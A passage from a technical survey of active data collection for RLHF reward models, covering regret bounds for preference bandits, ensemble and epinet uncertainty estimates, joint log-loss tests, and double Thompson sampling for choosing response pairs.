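Di and colleagues prove similar limits for two other rules. If the learner pairs the response with the highest estimated reward with its strongest plausible challenger, the limit is $1.5\gamma w_t$. If it picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus $\gamma$ times the width, the limit is $\gamma w_t$. Comparing these constants doesn't show which rule is better, because each rule produces different widths. In Di and colleagues' simulation of 4,000 rounds with five features and 32 responses, the rule with the $\gamma w_t$ limit and a randomised challenger rule both had slightly lower regret than Saha's rule.

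It remains to show that the widths can't stay large. Showing a pair of width $w_t$ multiplies the determinant of $V$ by exactly $1+w_t^2$. In the example, a comparison of formality would double the determinant from 101 to 202, while another comparison of detail would raise it only to 102. If every $z$ has length at most 1, the determinant after $T$ rounds is at most $(\lambda+T/d)^d$, so only a limited number of comparisons can be wide. This is the elliptical potential lemma. For $\lambda=1$ it gives

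$$\sum_{t=1}^Tw_t^2\le2d\log(1+T/d),\qquad\sum_{t=1}^Tw_t\le\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)}.$$

With ten features and 10,000 comparisons, the widths sum to at most about 1,180, so they average at most about 0.12. With a million comparisons, the average is at most 0.015.

Multiplying the sum by $\gamma$ gives cumulative regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the radius and the other from the widths. Average regret per round scales as $d/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. If the number of features doubles, keeping it constant also takes about four times as many labels.

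### What the assumptions do

Because the reward is linear in the features, a label on one pair can reduce the uncertainty about others. If the true reward depends on something the features leave out, the confidence widths still shrink as labels accumulate, but the estimates may converge to the wrong rewards. The same can happen if labellers share a bias that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't include, because the noise terms no longer average to zero.

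Limits on the length of the feature vectors keep the determinant from growing too fast, and limits on the weights keep reward differences small enough for $\kappa$ to be finite. The proof holds however the prompts arrive, even if an adversary chooses them, because it adds up the widths of whichever pairs the learner shows.

This freedom is lost when the aim is a small gap at the worst prompt. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an adversary picks each prompt's responses, no algorithm can guarantee that this gap shrinks as labels accumulate. For example, the responses to the first 99 prompts might differ only in how detailed they are, and those to the last prompt only in how formal they are. The learner might then pick the wrong response to the last prompt, however many labels it had collected for the first 99.

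### Choosing every pair in advance

$V$ doesn't depend on the labels, so a learner with a fixed pool of prompts and responses can calculate all its widths before anyone labels a pair. Scheid and colleagues use the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from experimental design, which guarantees an allocation of $T$ labels that leaves every feature difference in the pool with a width of at most about $\sqrt{d/T}$. If 100 labels can go to differences in detail or in formality, the allocation gives 50 to each, and both widths are 0.14. Putting all 100 on detail gives a width of 0.10 for detail and 1 for formality. For larger pools, the iterative Frank–Wolfe method finds an approximate solution.

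The final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest estimated reward, so its loss on any prompt is at most $\gamma$ times a width. The worst-prompt gap is therefore of order $d/\sqrt T$. Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for any algorithm that picks $T$ pairs from the pool. In the worst case, then, using early labels to choose later pairs can improve only the constants and logarithms. The improvement in constants could still be large, since the constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower bound.

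Scheid and colleagues argue that choosing pairs in advance suits labelling in practice, because developers can't wait for one answer before choosing the next pair. However, their theorems assume that feature vectors and weights each have length at most 1, so reward differences never exceed 2. When differences are larger, early labels are more useful because they help the learner find pairs that are close in reward.

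### Why lopsided comparisons give little information

$\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest possible slope in the problem. At a reward difference of $\Delta$, the reciprocal of the slope is $2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}$. The last column of the table shows roughly how many times one pair must be compared to estimate its reward difference with a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward difference | Better response wins | Slope | 1/slope | Comparisons needed |
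|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 | 230 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 22,000 | 88,000 |

A weak response wins about once in 3,000 comparisons against an opponent whose reward is 8 points higher, and about once in 8,100 if the gap is 9 points. A few labels are enough to show that the opponent is better, but measuring the gap takes many. This matters when the learner judges strong responses by comparing them with weak ones, because two strong responses whose rewards differ by a full point can both win almost every time.

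Ben Yahmed et al. give $\kappa$ as 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5. They and Das et al. define $\kappa$ as the reciprocal of the slope, as this report does. Di et al. and Ji et al. write $\kappa_\mu$ for the slope itself, so it appears in the denominators of their bounds.

The design matrix counts every comparison equally, however lopsided it is. Das and colleagues' theoretical algorithm corrects this by weighting each comparison by its estimated slope:

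$$H=\lambda I+\sum_s\sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta)\,z_sz_s^\top.$$

If the 100 comparisons of detail each had a reward difference of 4, the width along $(1,0)$ would be 0.60 under $H$ but only 0.10 under $V$, which is too optimistic. The standard bound corrects for this by multiplying the width from $V$ by $\kappa=57$, but the result, 5.6, is much too pessimistic.

The most informative pairs have similar rewards but very different features. Scheid and colleagues point out that comparing two excellent responses with nearly the same features gives little information, because their feature difference $z$ is close to zero.

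Di and colleagues look at lopsided comparisons from the other side, because these also have less label noise. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance of the label in round $t$, which equals $p(1-p)$ if the first response wins with probability $p$. Their algorithm estimates these variances from the labels and has regret of order

$$\kappa d\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}+\kappa^2d.$$

They note that if the labels had no noise, regret would be only of order $d$. With finite Bradley–Terry rewards, however, labels always have some noise. Their variance, $p(1-p)$, is also the slope of the logistic curve, so as the noise approaches zero, the smallest slope does too, and $\kappa$ grows without limit. If every comparison had the smallest slope, the main term would be $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, which is smaller than $\kappa d\sqrt T$ by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. But a learner with low regret ends up comparing responses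 with similar rewards, where the variance is close to its maximum of 1/4 and the improvement is at most a factor of two.

A large $\kappa$ doesn't necessarily mean high regret. Di and colleagues multiplied the weights in their simulation by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and their algorithm's regret fell as the multiplier rose. At a multiplier of 4, some reward differences were at least 8, so $\kappa$ was at least 3,000. Larger reward differences increase $\kappa$, but they also make poor responses easier to identify, which the worst-case bound doesn't reflect.

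Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a bound for general reward classes. Its main term depends on the slope near the best response, and $\kappa$ appears only in a lower-order term. A learner that mostly compares good responses with each other encounters low slopes only in its early rounds. The lower-order term can still be larger than the main term when there are few labels and $\kappa$ is in the thousands.

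### Exploring through win rates

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential factor by changing the opponent. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward difference, so $\kappa$ is roughly $e^{R_{\max}}$. Earlier optimistic methods for online RLHF add a bonus for high predicted reward to the log-loss, and the number of labels their guarantees require grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$.

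Suppose the best response has reward 10, the current policy's response has reward 8, and the opponent has reward 0. The current response's reward is 2 points lower than the best one's, but its chance of beating the opponent is only 0.03 percentage points lower. Against an opponent with reward 7.5, the best response wins 92% of the time and the current one 62%, a difference that a learner can detect with few labels.

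In each stage of Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, one response comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed policy, the sampler. The learner fits the labels with an optimistic bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler. The trained policy then becomes the next stage's sampler. The first sampler is the reference policy, which may be far worse than the best policy. The learner can't identify the best response from comparisons with this sampler, but it can identify one that wins well over half the time, and that response must have a noticeably higher reward than the sampler's. After about $R_{\max}$ stages, the sampler is good enough for the final comparisons to be close.

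The proof bounds the shortfall in win rate first, which doesn't involve $\kappa$. It then converts that shortfall into lost reward. If a response is at most 1 better than its opponent, its loss is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate. The final policy has an average gap of at most $\epsilon$ after a number of labels of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log M}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of reward models under consideration.

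This bound grows more slowly than an exponential in $R_{\max}$ but isn't always smaller. The standard regret bound of $\kappa d\sqrt T$ implies a number of labels proportional to $\kappa^2$. When $R_{\max}=4$, $\kappa^2$ is about 3,200 and $R_{\max}^7$ is about 16,000, but when $R_{\max}=10$, $\kappa^2$ is about 485 million and $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million. The theorem also assumes that the choice probabilities, rather than the rewards, are linear in $d$ features of the prompt and both responses. Linear rewards passed through a logistic curve don't generally satisfy this assumption, so the values of $d$ in the two bounds aren't comparable. The theorem further requires that the KL coefficient shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$ and that the best policy not be too far from the reference policy.

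Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model to supply the labels. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO's win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, which uses a reward-based bonus, and 72.4% for DPO without a bonus. These gains are small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of test prompts, SE-POPO's responses were also about 4% longer than DPO's.

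A separate test used DPO without a bonus to isolate the effect of the opponent. After three rounds, the trained model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% of the time when one came from the starting model. The printed average rewards for the third round are much higher with the starting model as opponent, which contradicts the paper's text. The two values are probably swapped, since the higher one matches the reward for ordinary DPO in the main results. The second-round rewards agree with the text, at −3.35 for two current responses and −4.09 with the starting model as opponent.

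### Upper and lower bounds

The next table leaves out logarithms of $T$ and constants, and uses $N$ for the number of responses to each prompt.

| Result | Quantity | Order | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, widest plausible pair (Saha) | Cumulative average regret | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | Linear rewards |
| Upper bound, layered algorithms (Saha; Bengs and colleagues) | Cumulative average regret | $\sqrt{dT\log N}$, with $\kappa$ omitted | $N$ responses per prompt |
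| Upper bound, Di and colleagues | Cumulative average regret | $\kappa d\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}+\kappa^2d$ | Linear rewards |
| Upper bound, Scheid and colleagues | Worst-prompt gap | $d/\sqrt T$ | Fixed pool, reward differences up to 2 |
| Upper bound, Chen and colleagues | Average gap | $\sqrt{dR_{\max}^7\log M/T}$ | Linear choice probabilities |
| Lower bound, Saha | Cumulative average regret | $\sqrt{dT}$ | Linear rewards |
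| Lower bound, Bengs and colleagues | Cumulative better-response regret | $\sqrt{dT}$ | Feature vectors of length at most 1 |
| Lower bound, Bengs and colleagues | Cumulative better-response regret | $d\sqrt T$ | Each feature between −1 and 1 |
| Lower bound, Scheid and colleagues | Worst-prompt gap | $d/\sqrt T$ | $d\ge16$ and $T\ge d^2$ |

The difference between $d\sqrt T$ and $\sqrt{dT}$ comes partly from the number of responses. With $N$ responses, the learner only needs accurate estimates of the differences between them, so a factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$ can replace one factor of $\sqrt d$. The layered algorithms do this by dividing the labels into separate groups with increasing precision, so that the noise in a group's labels doesn't affect which pairs go into that group. With 768 features and 100 candidate responses, $\sqrt{d\log N}$ is about 13 times smaller than $d$. The advantage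 disappears when $N$ grows exponentially with $d$, as Di and colleagues note.

Bengs and colleagues claim an upper bound of order $\sqrt{dT}\log T$ on the regret of CoLSTIM, their version of the challenger rule, but Di and colleagues and Ben Yahmed and colleagues list the bound as $d\sqrt T$. Scheid and colleagues object that Bengs and colleagues' proof relies on an error bound for ordinary least squares, although CoLSTIM fits its weights by maximum likelihood.

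None of the lower bounds contains $\kappa$, so they don't show how much of that factor is avoidable. Das and colleagues' bound on the worst-prompt gap contains $\sqrt\kappa$. They believe this factor is unavoidable when the reward can be any real number, and they give an argument for this but no matching lower bound.

The dependence on $d$ is a problem even when $\kappa$ is small. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 features in its last layer, so Scheid and colleagues' condition $T\ge d^2$ would require about 590,000 labels. Das and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 features used a pool of only 5,000 comparisons. The elliptical potential argument gives a smaller bound if we keep the determinant of $V$ instead of replacing it with its largest possible value. If nearly all the feature differences lie along 20 directions, the sum of squared widths grows roughly as if there were only 20 features.

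## Estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model

A linear reward model has a formula for its confidence widths because its features are fixed. In RLHF, developers usually also train the language model that produces the features, so the features change as labels arrive and the formula no longer applies. Practical systems instead approximate the set of plausible reward models. Most do this by training several reward models on the same comparisons and measuring how much their predictions differ.

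### Widths from embeddings and gradients

One option is to keep the formula and let $\phi(x,y)$ be the language model's last-layer embedding, the list of numbers from which it predicts the next word. With 4,096 features, the design matrix has about 17 million entries, which is small compared with the language model. The formula still works if developers freeze the language model. But if they train it, every past feature difference changes, and the learner has to run all the labelled pairs through the updated model to rebuild the matrix.

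Gradient features account for training in every layer. Let $g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)$ be the gradient of the reward, which lists how much the reward changes when each parameter changes slightly. If training moves the parameters by a small amount $\delta$, the reward changes by about $g(x,y)^\top\delta$. This change is linear in $g$, so $g$ can replace $\phi$, and the width of a comparison then depends on the difference between two gradients. There is one feature per parameter, so the design matrix for a model with nine billion parameters would have about $8\times10^{19}$ entries. The learner therefore has to compress the gradients, use only a few layers or keep only the diagonal of the matrix. The linear approximation also gets worse as training moves the parameters further.

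An ensemble estimates uncertainty without a matrix. It usually consists of several small networks, called heads, that each turn the same embedding into a reward. The part of the language model that produces the embedding, called the backbone, takes the most compute, but it only has to run once per response, however many heads there are.

### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

Suppose an ensemble has four heads, and each predicts the chance that the first response in a pair wins.

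| Pair | Predictions of the four heads | Average | Variance | Expected information from a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D against E | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| F against G | 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| H against I | 70%, 70%, 90%, 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.05 bits |

D and E are a known tie. A labeller would be equally likely to choose either, and it wouldn't matter which one the policy gave. The heads also predict 50% on average for F against G, but half strongly favour F and half strongly favour G. If F won, the label would be nine times as likely under the last two heads as under the first two.

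The margin is the size of the average predicted reward difference. It is zero for the first two pairs, so a rule that picks the smallest margin can't distinguish the known tie from the most informative pair. It would also pick the tie over the pair H and I, which has a margin of about 1.5 but would give the learner some information.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested a rule of this kind, uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) describes Ji and colleagues' method as selecting the smallest estimated reward gap, but that estimate is optimistic, so it partly allows for uncertainty.

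With $K$ heads that predict $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and average $\bar p$, the variance of a label splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}.$$

For F against G, this is $0.25=0.09+0.16$. For D against E, it is $0.25=0.25+0$. Asghari and colleagues use the second part to measure how informative a pair is. Melo and colleagues use a similar split with entropy $\mathcal H$ in place of variance, which gives the last column of the table:

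$$U=\mathcal H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_k\mathcal H(p_k).$$

The distinction matters because most of the variance in preference labels is noise. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average, which implies an average noise variance of 0.19. The total variance of a binary label can't exceed 0.25, so a learner with accurate estimates would have an average epistemic variance of at most 0.06 on those pairs. Selecting pairs by total uncertainty would therefore mostly pick noisy ones. Gleave and Irving suspect that this is why uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection in their experiment.

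The spread also has to be measured on the difference in reward between the two responses. Melikidze and colleagues calculate a mean and standard deviation for each response separately, then compare the upper limit for one response with the lower limit for the other. In the earlier example, one reward model scores the pair 5 and 4, and another scores it −2 and −3. With limits one standard deviation either side of the mean, the separate calculation gives a plausible difference of −6 to 8, although the scores differ by 1 under both models. Taking the difference within each head before measuring the spread avoids this problem and adds almost no computation.

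### Rewards with a random index

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) defines a general class of models that includes ensembles. An epistemic neural network takes a second input $z$, the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A reward model of this kind outputs $r(x,y,z)$. Each value of $z$ gives one complete reward model, and the variation in reward across values of $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. To compare two responses, the learner must use the same $z$ for both, so that any amount $z$ adds equally to both rewards cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

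For an ensemble, $z$ is the index of a head. Another choice is dropout, which switches off a random set of units in the network. Developers normally use it only during training, but if they leave it on afterwards, each set of missing units acts as a different $z$. Dropout needs no additional parameters, but the spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate and the fitted weights, and with a fixed rate it may not shrink as labels accumulate. If a head relies on one unit and dropout removes that unit 10% of the time, the predictions will keep varying even after a million labels. Osband and colleagues note that several papers have found dropout to be a poor approximation to Bayesian uncertainty.

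Their own design is the epinet, a small network that takes the base network's features and a vector $z$ of random numbers:

$$f(x,z)=\underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}}+\underbrace{\sigma^L(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{trained}}+\underbrace{\sigma^P(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{fixed and random}}.$$

Here $x$ is the whole input. The base network runs once, and the learner can then try many values of $z$ with little extra compute. During training, the epinet's errors don't change the base network's features. Osband and colleagues found that this made the results more reliable.

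### Keeping the heads different

Heads that all learn from the same labels may give similar rewards even to responses unlike any that labellers have seen. The small spread in their rewards would then understate the uncertainty.

One remedy is to give each head random initial weights $\tilde\theta_k$ and penalise it for moving away from them. This pulls each head towards a different random function, so the heads' predictions differ wherever the labels don't force them to agree. An ordinary penalty would pull all the weights towards zero, and so all the heads towards the same function.

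Another remedy is to add a fixed random network to each head:

$$r_k(x,y)=\text{prior}_k(x,y)+\text{trained}_k(x,y).$$

Training never changes the prior network. Suppose the true reward difference for a pair is 1, and two prior networks give differences of 2 and −2. With enough labels on that pair, the trained networks learn to contribute −1 and 3, so both heads predict 1. On a very different pair, the trained networks haven't learned to correct for the priors, so the heads' predictions still differ because their priors are random.

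Osband and colleagues prove that, in a linear problem, a linear epinet with a random prior matches exact Bayesian regression as the number of components in $z$ grows. For a suitable choice of $\lambda$, the spread of its predictions is then proportional to the linear confidence width $w$. The proof assumes numerical labels with Gaussian noise, so it does not cover comparisons.

The proof also requires adding different noise to the labels for each $z$. Without it, the heads differ too little. In the earlier example, 100 comparisons of detail left a width of 0.10 in that direction. Suppose we fit heads by least squares to 100 such labels, with $\lambda=1$ and a standard deviation of 1 for both the label noise and the initial weights. If all the heads are fitted to the same labels, their weights on detail will have a standard deviation of only $1/101$, or about 0.01. The random initial weights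 account for the uncertainty before any labels were collected, but not for the uncertainty caused by noise in the labels.

Bootstrapping, which trains each head on a different random subset of the labels, has a similar effect to adding noise. Osband and colleagues recommend it when label noise is large and varies between inputs, as it does in preference data. Gleave and Irving found that it improved their uncertainty estimates slightly, but within the margin of error.

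### The 2024 and 2026 systems

The systems that Dwaracherla and colleagues built in 2024 and Asghari and colleagues built in 2026 show how the designs have changed.

| | 2024 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Gemini Nano, frozen | Gemma 9B, trained through the point-estimate head |
| Point-estimate head | None | One, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
| Trained ensemble heads | 10, with two hidden layers of 128 units | 100, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
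| Fixed prior networks | None | 100, with two hidden layers of 256 units |
| What keeps the heads different | Penalty for leaving the initial weights | Prior networks |
| New labels per update | 32 | 64 |

In the 2024 system, $z$ is a whole number from 1 to 10 that selects one of ten heads. After every 32 labels, the learner trains all the heads on random batches from the most recent 3,200 comparisons. The penalty has the form $\lambda\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|$, where $\theta$ contains the weights of all the heads, and $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to the total number of labels, so the initial weights matter less as evidence accumulates. However, the learner discards older comparisons, so by the 40,000th label it trains on only the latest 8%, whereas a linear design matrix includes every comparison.

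The main limitation of the 2024 system is that its backbone is frozen, so the heads can only use information already in Gemini Nano's embedding. Dwaracherla and colleagues expect that training the backbone too would improve performance.

The 2026 system trains the backbone separately from the ensemble heads it uses to estimate uncertainty. For each batch of 64 labels, the learner first updates the backbone and the point-estimate head together, as in an ordinary reward model. It then freezes the backbone and updates each of the 100 trained ensemble heads on the same labels. With $z=0$, the model outputs the point estimate, which the learner uses to train the policy. With $z$ from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of the matching prior network and trained head, and the learner uses these rewards to choose pairs.

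This arrangement prevents the 100 heads from making conflicting updates to the backbone, but it may make their spread a less reliable measure of uncertainty. The prior networks' weights are fixed, but their inputs change whenever the backbone does, so the spread can change for reasons unrelated to how much has been learned. The point-estimate head might also train the backbone to drop information that hasn't affected any label so far, and the ensemble's spread couldn't then reflect uncertainty about that information.

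More heads make it easier to represent unlikely possibilities. If 5% of plausible reward models favour a certain response, there is a 60% chance that ten independent draws would include none of those models, compared with 0.6% for 100 draws. In the 2024 system, though, performance improved little beyond about ten heads. Neither paper describes bootstrapping or adding noise to the labels, but Asghari and colleagues say they leave out details needed to reproduce their work.

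### Why joint predictions are the relevant test

The usual test of a reward model is its log-loss on one label at a time, called marginal log-loss. This can't show whether the learner has separated epistemic uncertainty from noise, because a known tie and an unresolved comparison can both produce a prediction of 50%. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. The first person's answer doesn't help predict the next if people are split, but it determines all the others if everyone sees the same animal and the network hasn't learned which.

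A joint prediction assigns a probability to a whole set of labels $o_1,\dots,o_\tau$:

$$\hat P(o_1,\dots,o_\tau)=\mathbb E_z\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\hat P(o_t\mid z)\Big].$$

Suppose F beats G 90% of the time, and nine of ten labellers choose F. A model that always predicts 50% treats the labels as ten coin flips and has a joint log-loss of 6.9. The ensemble also predicts 50% for the first label, so its marginal log-loss is the same. But its joint probability for the ten labels is $\tfrac12(0.9^9\times0.1+0.1^9\times0.9)$, or about 0.019, which gives a log-loss of 3.9. The test also penalises excessive epistemic uncertainty. If F and G were tied and the labels split five each, the ensemble's log-loss would be 12.0, compared with 6.9 for the coin flips.

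Osband and colleagues prove that good marginal predictions don't guarantee good decisions. Suppose two labels always match and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner guesses both and earns 1 if exactly one guess is right, and nothing otherwise. Opposite guesses always earn 1, while identical guesses earn nothing. If a model treats the labels as independent, both strategies have a predicted average reward of 0.5, so the model can't identify the better one. By contrast, if a model's joint log-loss exceeds the minimum by $\epsilon$, decisions based on it lose at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ in expected reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An excess of 0.02 therefore lowers expected reward by at most 0.2.

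Labels on randomly chosen inputs are nearly independent, so a test of joint predictions would need very large sets of inputs to distinguish good models from bad ones. Dyadic sampling avoids this by drawing two inputs at random and filling the set with repeats of those two. On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues found that an epinet had a much lower dyadic joint log-loss than an ensemble of 100 full networks, although the whole model was smaller than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also reports much better joint predictions from an epinet than from an ensemble.

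Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the dyadic test on reward models trained on 40,000 queries. The ten-head ensemble and a single point estimate had similar marginal log-loss, but the ensemble's joint log-loss was much lower. This shows that the spread between heads carried information about what further labels would reveal. However, a point estimate is fairly easy to beat on joint log-loss because it has to treat repeated labels as independent. The researchers had also used joint log-loss to choose the learning rates. Because each set repeats the same two comparisons, the test provides little evidence about whether the ensemble can predict how a label on one pair should change its predictions for a similar pair, which a learner with few labels depends on.

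Asghari and colleagues report no log-loss test for the 2026 system. In their examples, its spread was smallest for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." and largest for "positive" against "Neutral." This ordering is sensible, but it comes from the heads' initial weights, before any labels. The examples show that random networks tend to give similar rewards to texts with similar embeddings, but they don't test whether the spread shrinks correctly as labels arrive.

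### Tests on human comparisons

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member was a full copy of one pretrained model with 417 million parameters. The copies started with different random final layers and trained on different bootstrap samples, and training changed all their weights. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained a label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels in total. Choosing the comparison with the largest variance between members' predictions did not significantly improve accuracy over choosing at random.

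To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, they trained a model on the full dataset and used its probabilities as the truth. They could then measure each new ensemble's error exactly and compare it with the variance between members. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so the variance was a poor guide to which pairs the ensemble got wrong. The average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that responses given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time.

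Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, but they didn't test separately pretrained models. Heads on a shared backbone could have the same problem, since they all receive the same embedding. Their ensemble had neither prior networks nor a penalty that pulled its members towards different initial weights, so the result doesn't show that those remedies fail. The learner also had to choose from existing pairs of summaries, which may leave less room for improvement than picking two responses from a large candidate set.

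Melo and colleagues found that choosing the pairs with the highest $U$ can also produce batches of overlapping pairs. They trained an ensemble of small networks on the embeddings of a frozen seven-billion-parameter model and used it to choose batches this way. On the same dataset of Reddit posts, this again did no better than random selection, though it helped on a separate set of news articles. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. Two pairs of summaries of the same post can both have a high $U$, but once the learner has a label for one, the other may add little information. Scoring pairs one at a time misses this overlap, which a good joint prediction would capture.

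Exact joint scores for a whole batch take too much computation, so Melo and colleagues add a simpler term to $U$. It gives higher scores to prompts whose embeddings have few labelled prompts nearby, and the learner updates it after each choice within a batch. With this term, their method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict choices equally well on the Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on the news articles. On the Reddit posts, the saving was about the same with larger backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters, and $U$ alone still gave no benefit. The added term doesn't depend on the labels, and Melo and colleagues warn that it could favour nonsensical prompts if their embeddings are spread far apart.

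## Drawing both responses by Thompson sampling

An ensemble gives the learner a set of plausible reward models, but the learner still needs a rule for choosing a pair from them. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. Dwaracherla and colleagues use a version for comparisons called double Thompson sampling, which makes two such draws. For each prompt, the learner does the following:

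1. Sample $N$ candidate responses from the language model.
2. Pick one head of the ensemble at random and take the candidate that it scores highest.
3. Pick a head at random again and take the candidate that this head scores highest.
4. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 3 until they differ.
5. After $K$ failed tries, draw the second response uniformly at random from the candidates.

Apart from the fallback in step 5, the learner only shows responses that at least one head ranks first, so both are plausibly optimal. If a share $p_i$ of the heads ranks response $i$ first, the chance that the learner compares $i$ with $j$ is

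$$\frac{p_ip_j}{1-p_i}+\frac{p_ip_j}{1-p_j}.$$

The learner never has to calculate these shares, because drawing heads at random produces the right frequencies.

### Boltzmann sampling and infomax

Dwaracherla and colleagues compare this rule with two others that also choose from $N$ candidates. Boltzmann sampling uses a single reward estimate with no measure of uncertainty. It draws two different responses with probabilities proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$. A high temperature $\tau$ makes the choice nearly uniform, like passive collection, and a low one nearly always selects the two responses with the highest estimated rewards. Infomax uses each head of the ensemble to predict the probability that the first response in a pair wins, and picks the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

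We return to the three explanations of why the sky is blue, now with an ensemble of ten heads. A and B are correct but differ in length, and C is wrong.

| Heads | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | A |
| Three heads | 0 | −0.5 | −5 | A |
| Two heads | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | B |
| Two heads | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | B |
| Average | 0 | −0.1 | −3 | |

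A has the highest reward in six heads, B in four and C in none, although C's reward is the most uncertain. The next table shows how often each sampling rule would pick each pair. Boltzmann sampling uses the average rewards as its single estimate.

| Pair | Double Thompson sampling | Boltzmann sampling, $\tau=1$ | Variance used by infomax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Virtually 100% | 93% | 0.014 |
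| A and C | Virtually 0% | 4% | 0.017 |
| B and C | Virtually 0% | 3% | 0.026 |

Infomax would compare B with C. A few labels would be enough to estimate roughly how bad C is, and infomax would then choose other comparisons. But a candidate set can contain many poor responses with uncertain rewards, and each new prompt has its own set.

Boltzmann sampling does well in this example because the two plausibly optimal responses also have the highest average rewards. It does badly when a response that could be optimal has a low average reward. Suppose a fourth response, D, has a reward of 2 in two heads, which now rank it first, and −2 in the other eight, so its average is −1.2. One of those two heads previously ranked A first, and the other ranked B first. Double Thompson sampling would include D in about half of its comparisons. With $\tau=0.1$, Boltzmann sampling would include D in about 2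 of every 100,000 comparisons. Infomax would also choose D, but would compare it with C, because uncertainty about both rewards makes the variance larger.

### The original algorithm and comparisons of a response with itself

The name comes from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016), which considers a fixed list of $N$ actions and no prompts. Its algorithm doesn't assume that rewards exist. For each pair of actions, it keeps a separate probability distribution over the chance that one beats the other, based only on how often each has beaten the other. To choose the first action, it draws a chance of winning for every pair and takes the action that beats the most others in that draw. To choose the second, it draws new chances for every action against the first and takes the action with the highest chance.

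The first action is also a candidate for the second, with its chance of beating itself set at 50%. If no rival's draw exceeds 50%, the algorithm compares the first action with itself. Suppose there are only two actions, A and B, and A has won eight of their ten comparisons. When A is chosen first, B has about a 3% chance of being chosen second. The algorithm must eventually make such self-comparisons to keep average regret low, even though they provide no information.

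The redraw in the language-model version rules out pairs of identical responses. If all ten heads rank A first, all 30 tries will give A, and the learner then compares A with a random candidate. This is harmless with paid raters, and an occasional random opponent might reveal that all the heads are wrong. With a chatbot's users, these random comparisons would keep adding to average regret.

Wu and Liu also use confidence bounds to remove actions that are unlikely to be the winner. They give an example in which one action beats each of the others 50.1% of the time, while a second narrowly loses to it but always beats the rest. The second action would often have more wins in the random draws, so without the bounds the algorithm could keep choosing it for a long time. But in their experiments, the bounds rarely removed any actions.

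"Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits" proves that regret over $T$ comparisons of $N$ actions grows at most in proportion to $N^2\log T$. Regret here depends on how many other actions each shown action beats. If one action beats all the others, and certain ties do not occur, the bound improves to $N\log T+N^2\log\log T$. Both bounds grow more slowly in $T$ than the $\sqrt T$ bounds for linear rewards, but they contain a factor of $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between 50% and the chance that one action in a pair beats the other. For a pair that splits 51 to 49, this factor is 10,000. The algorithm also needs repeated comparisons of the same actions, whereas almost every prompt in RLHF has new responses. Drawing whole reward models avoids this problem because a label on one prompt changes the estimated rewards for others.

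### The Gemini Nano experiment

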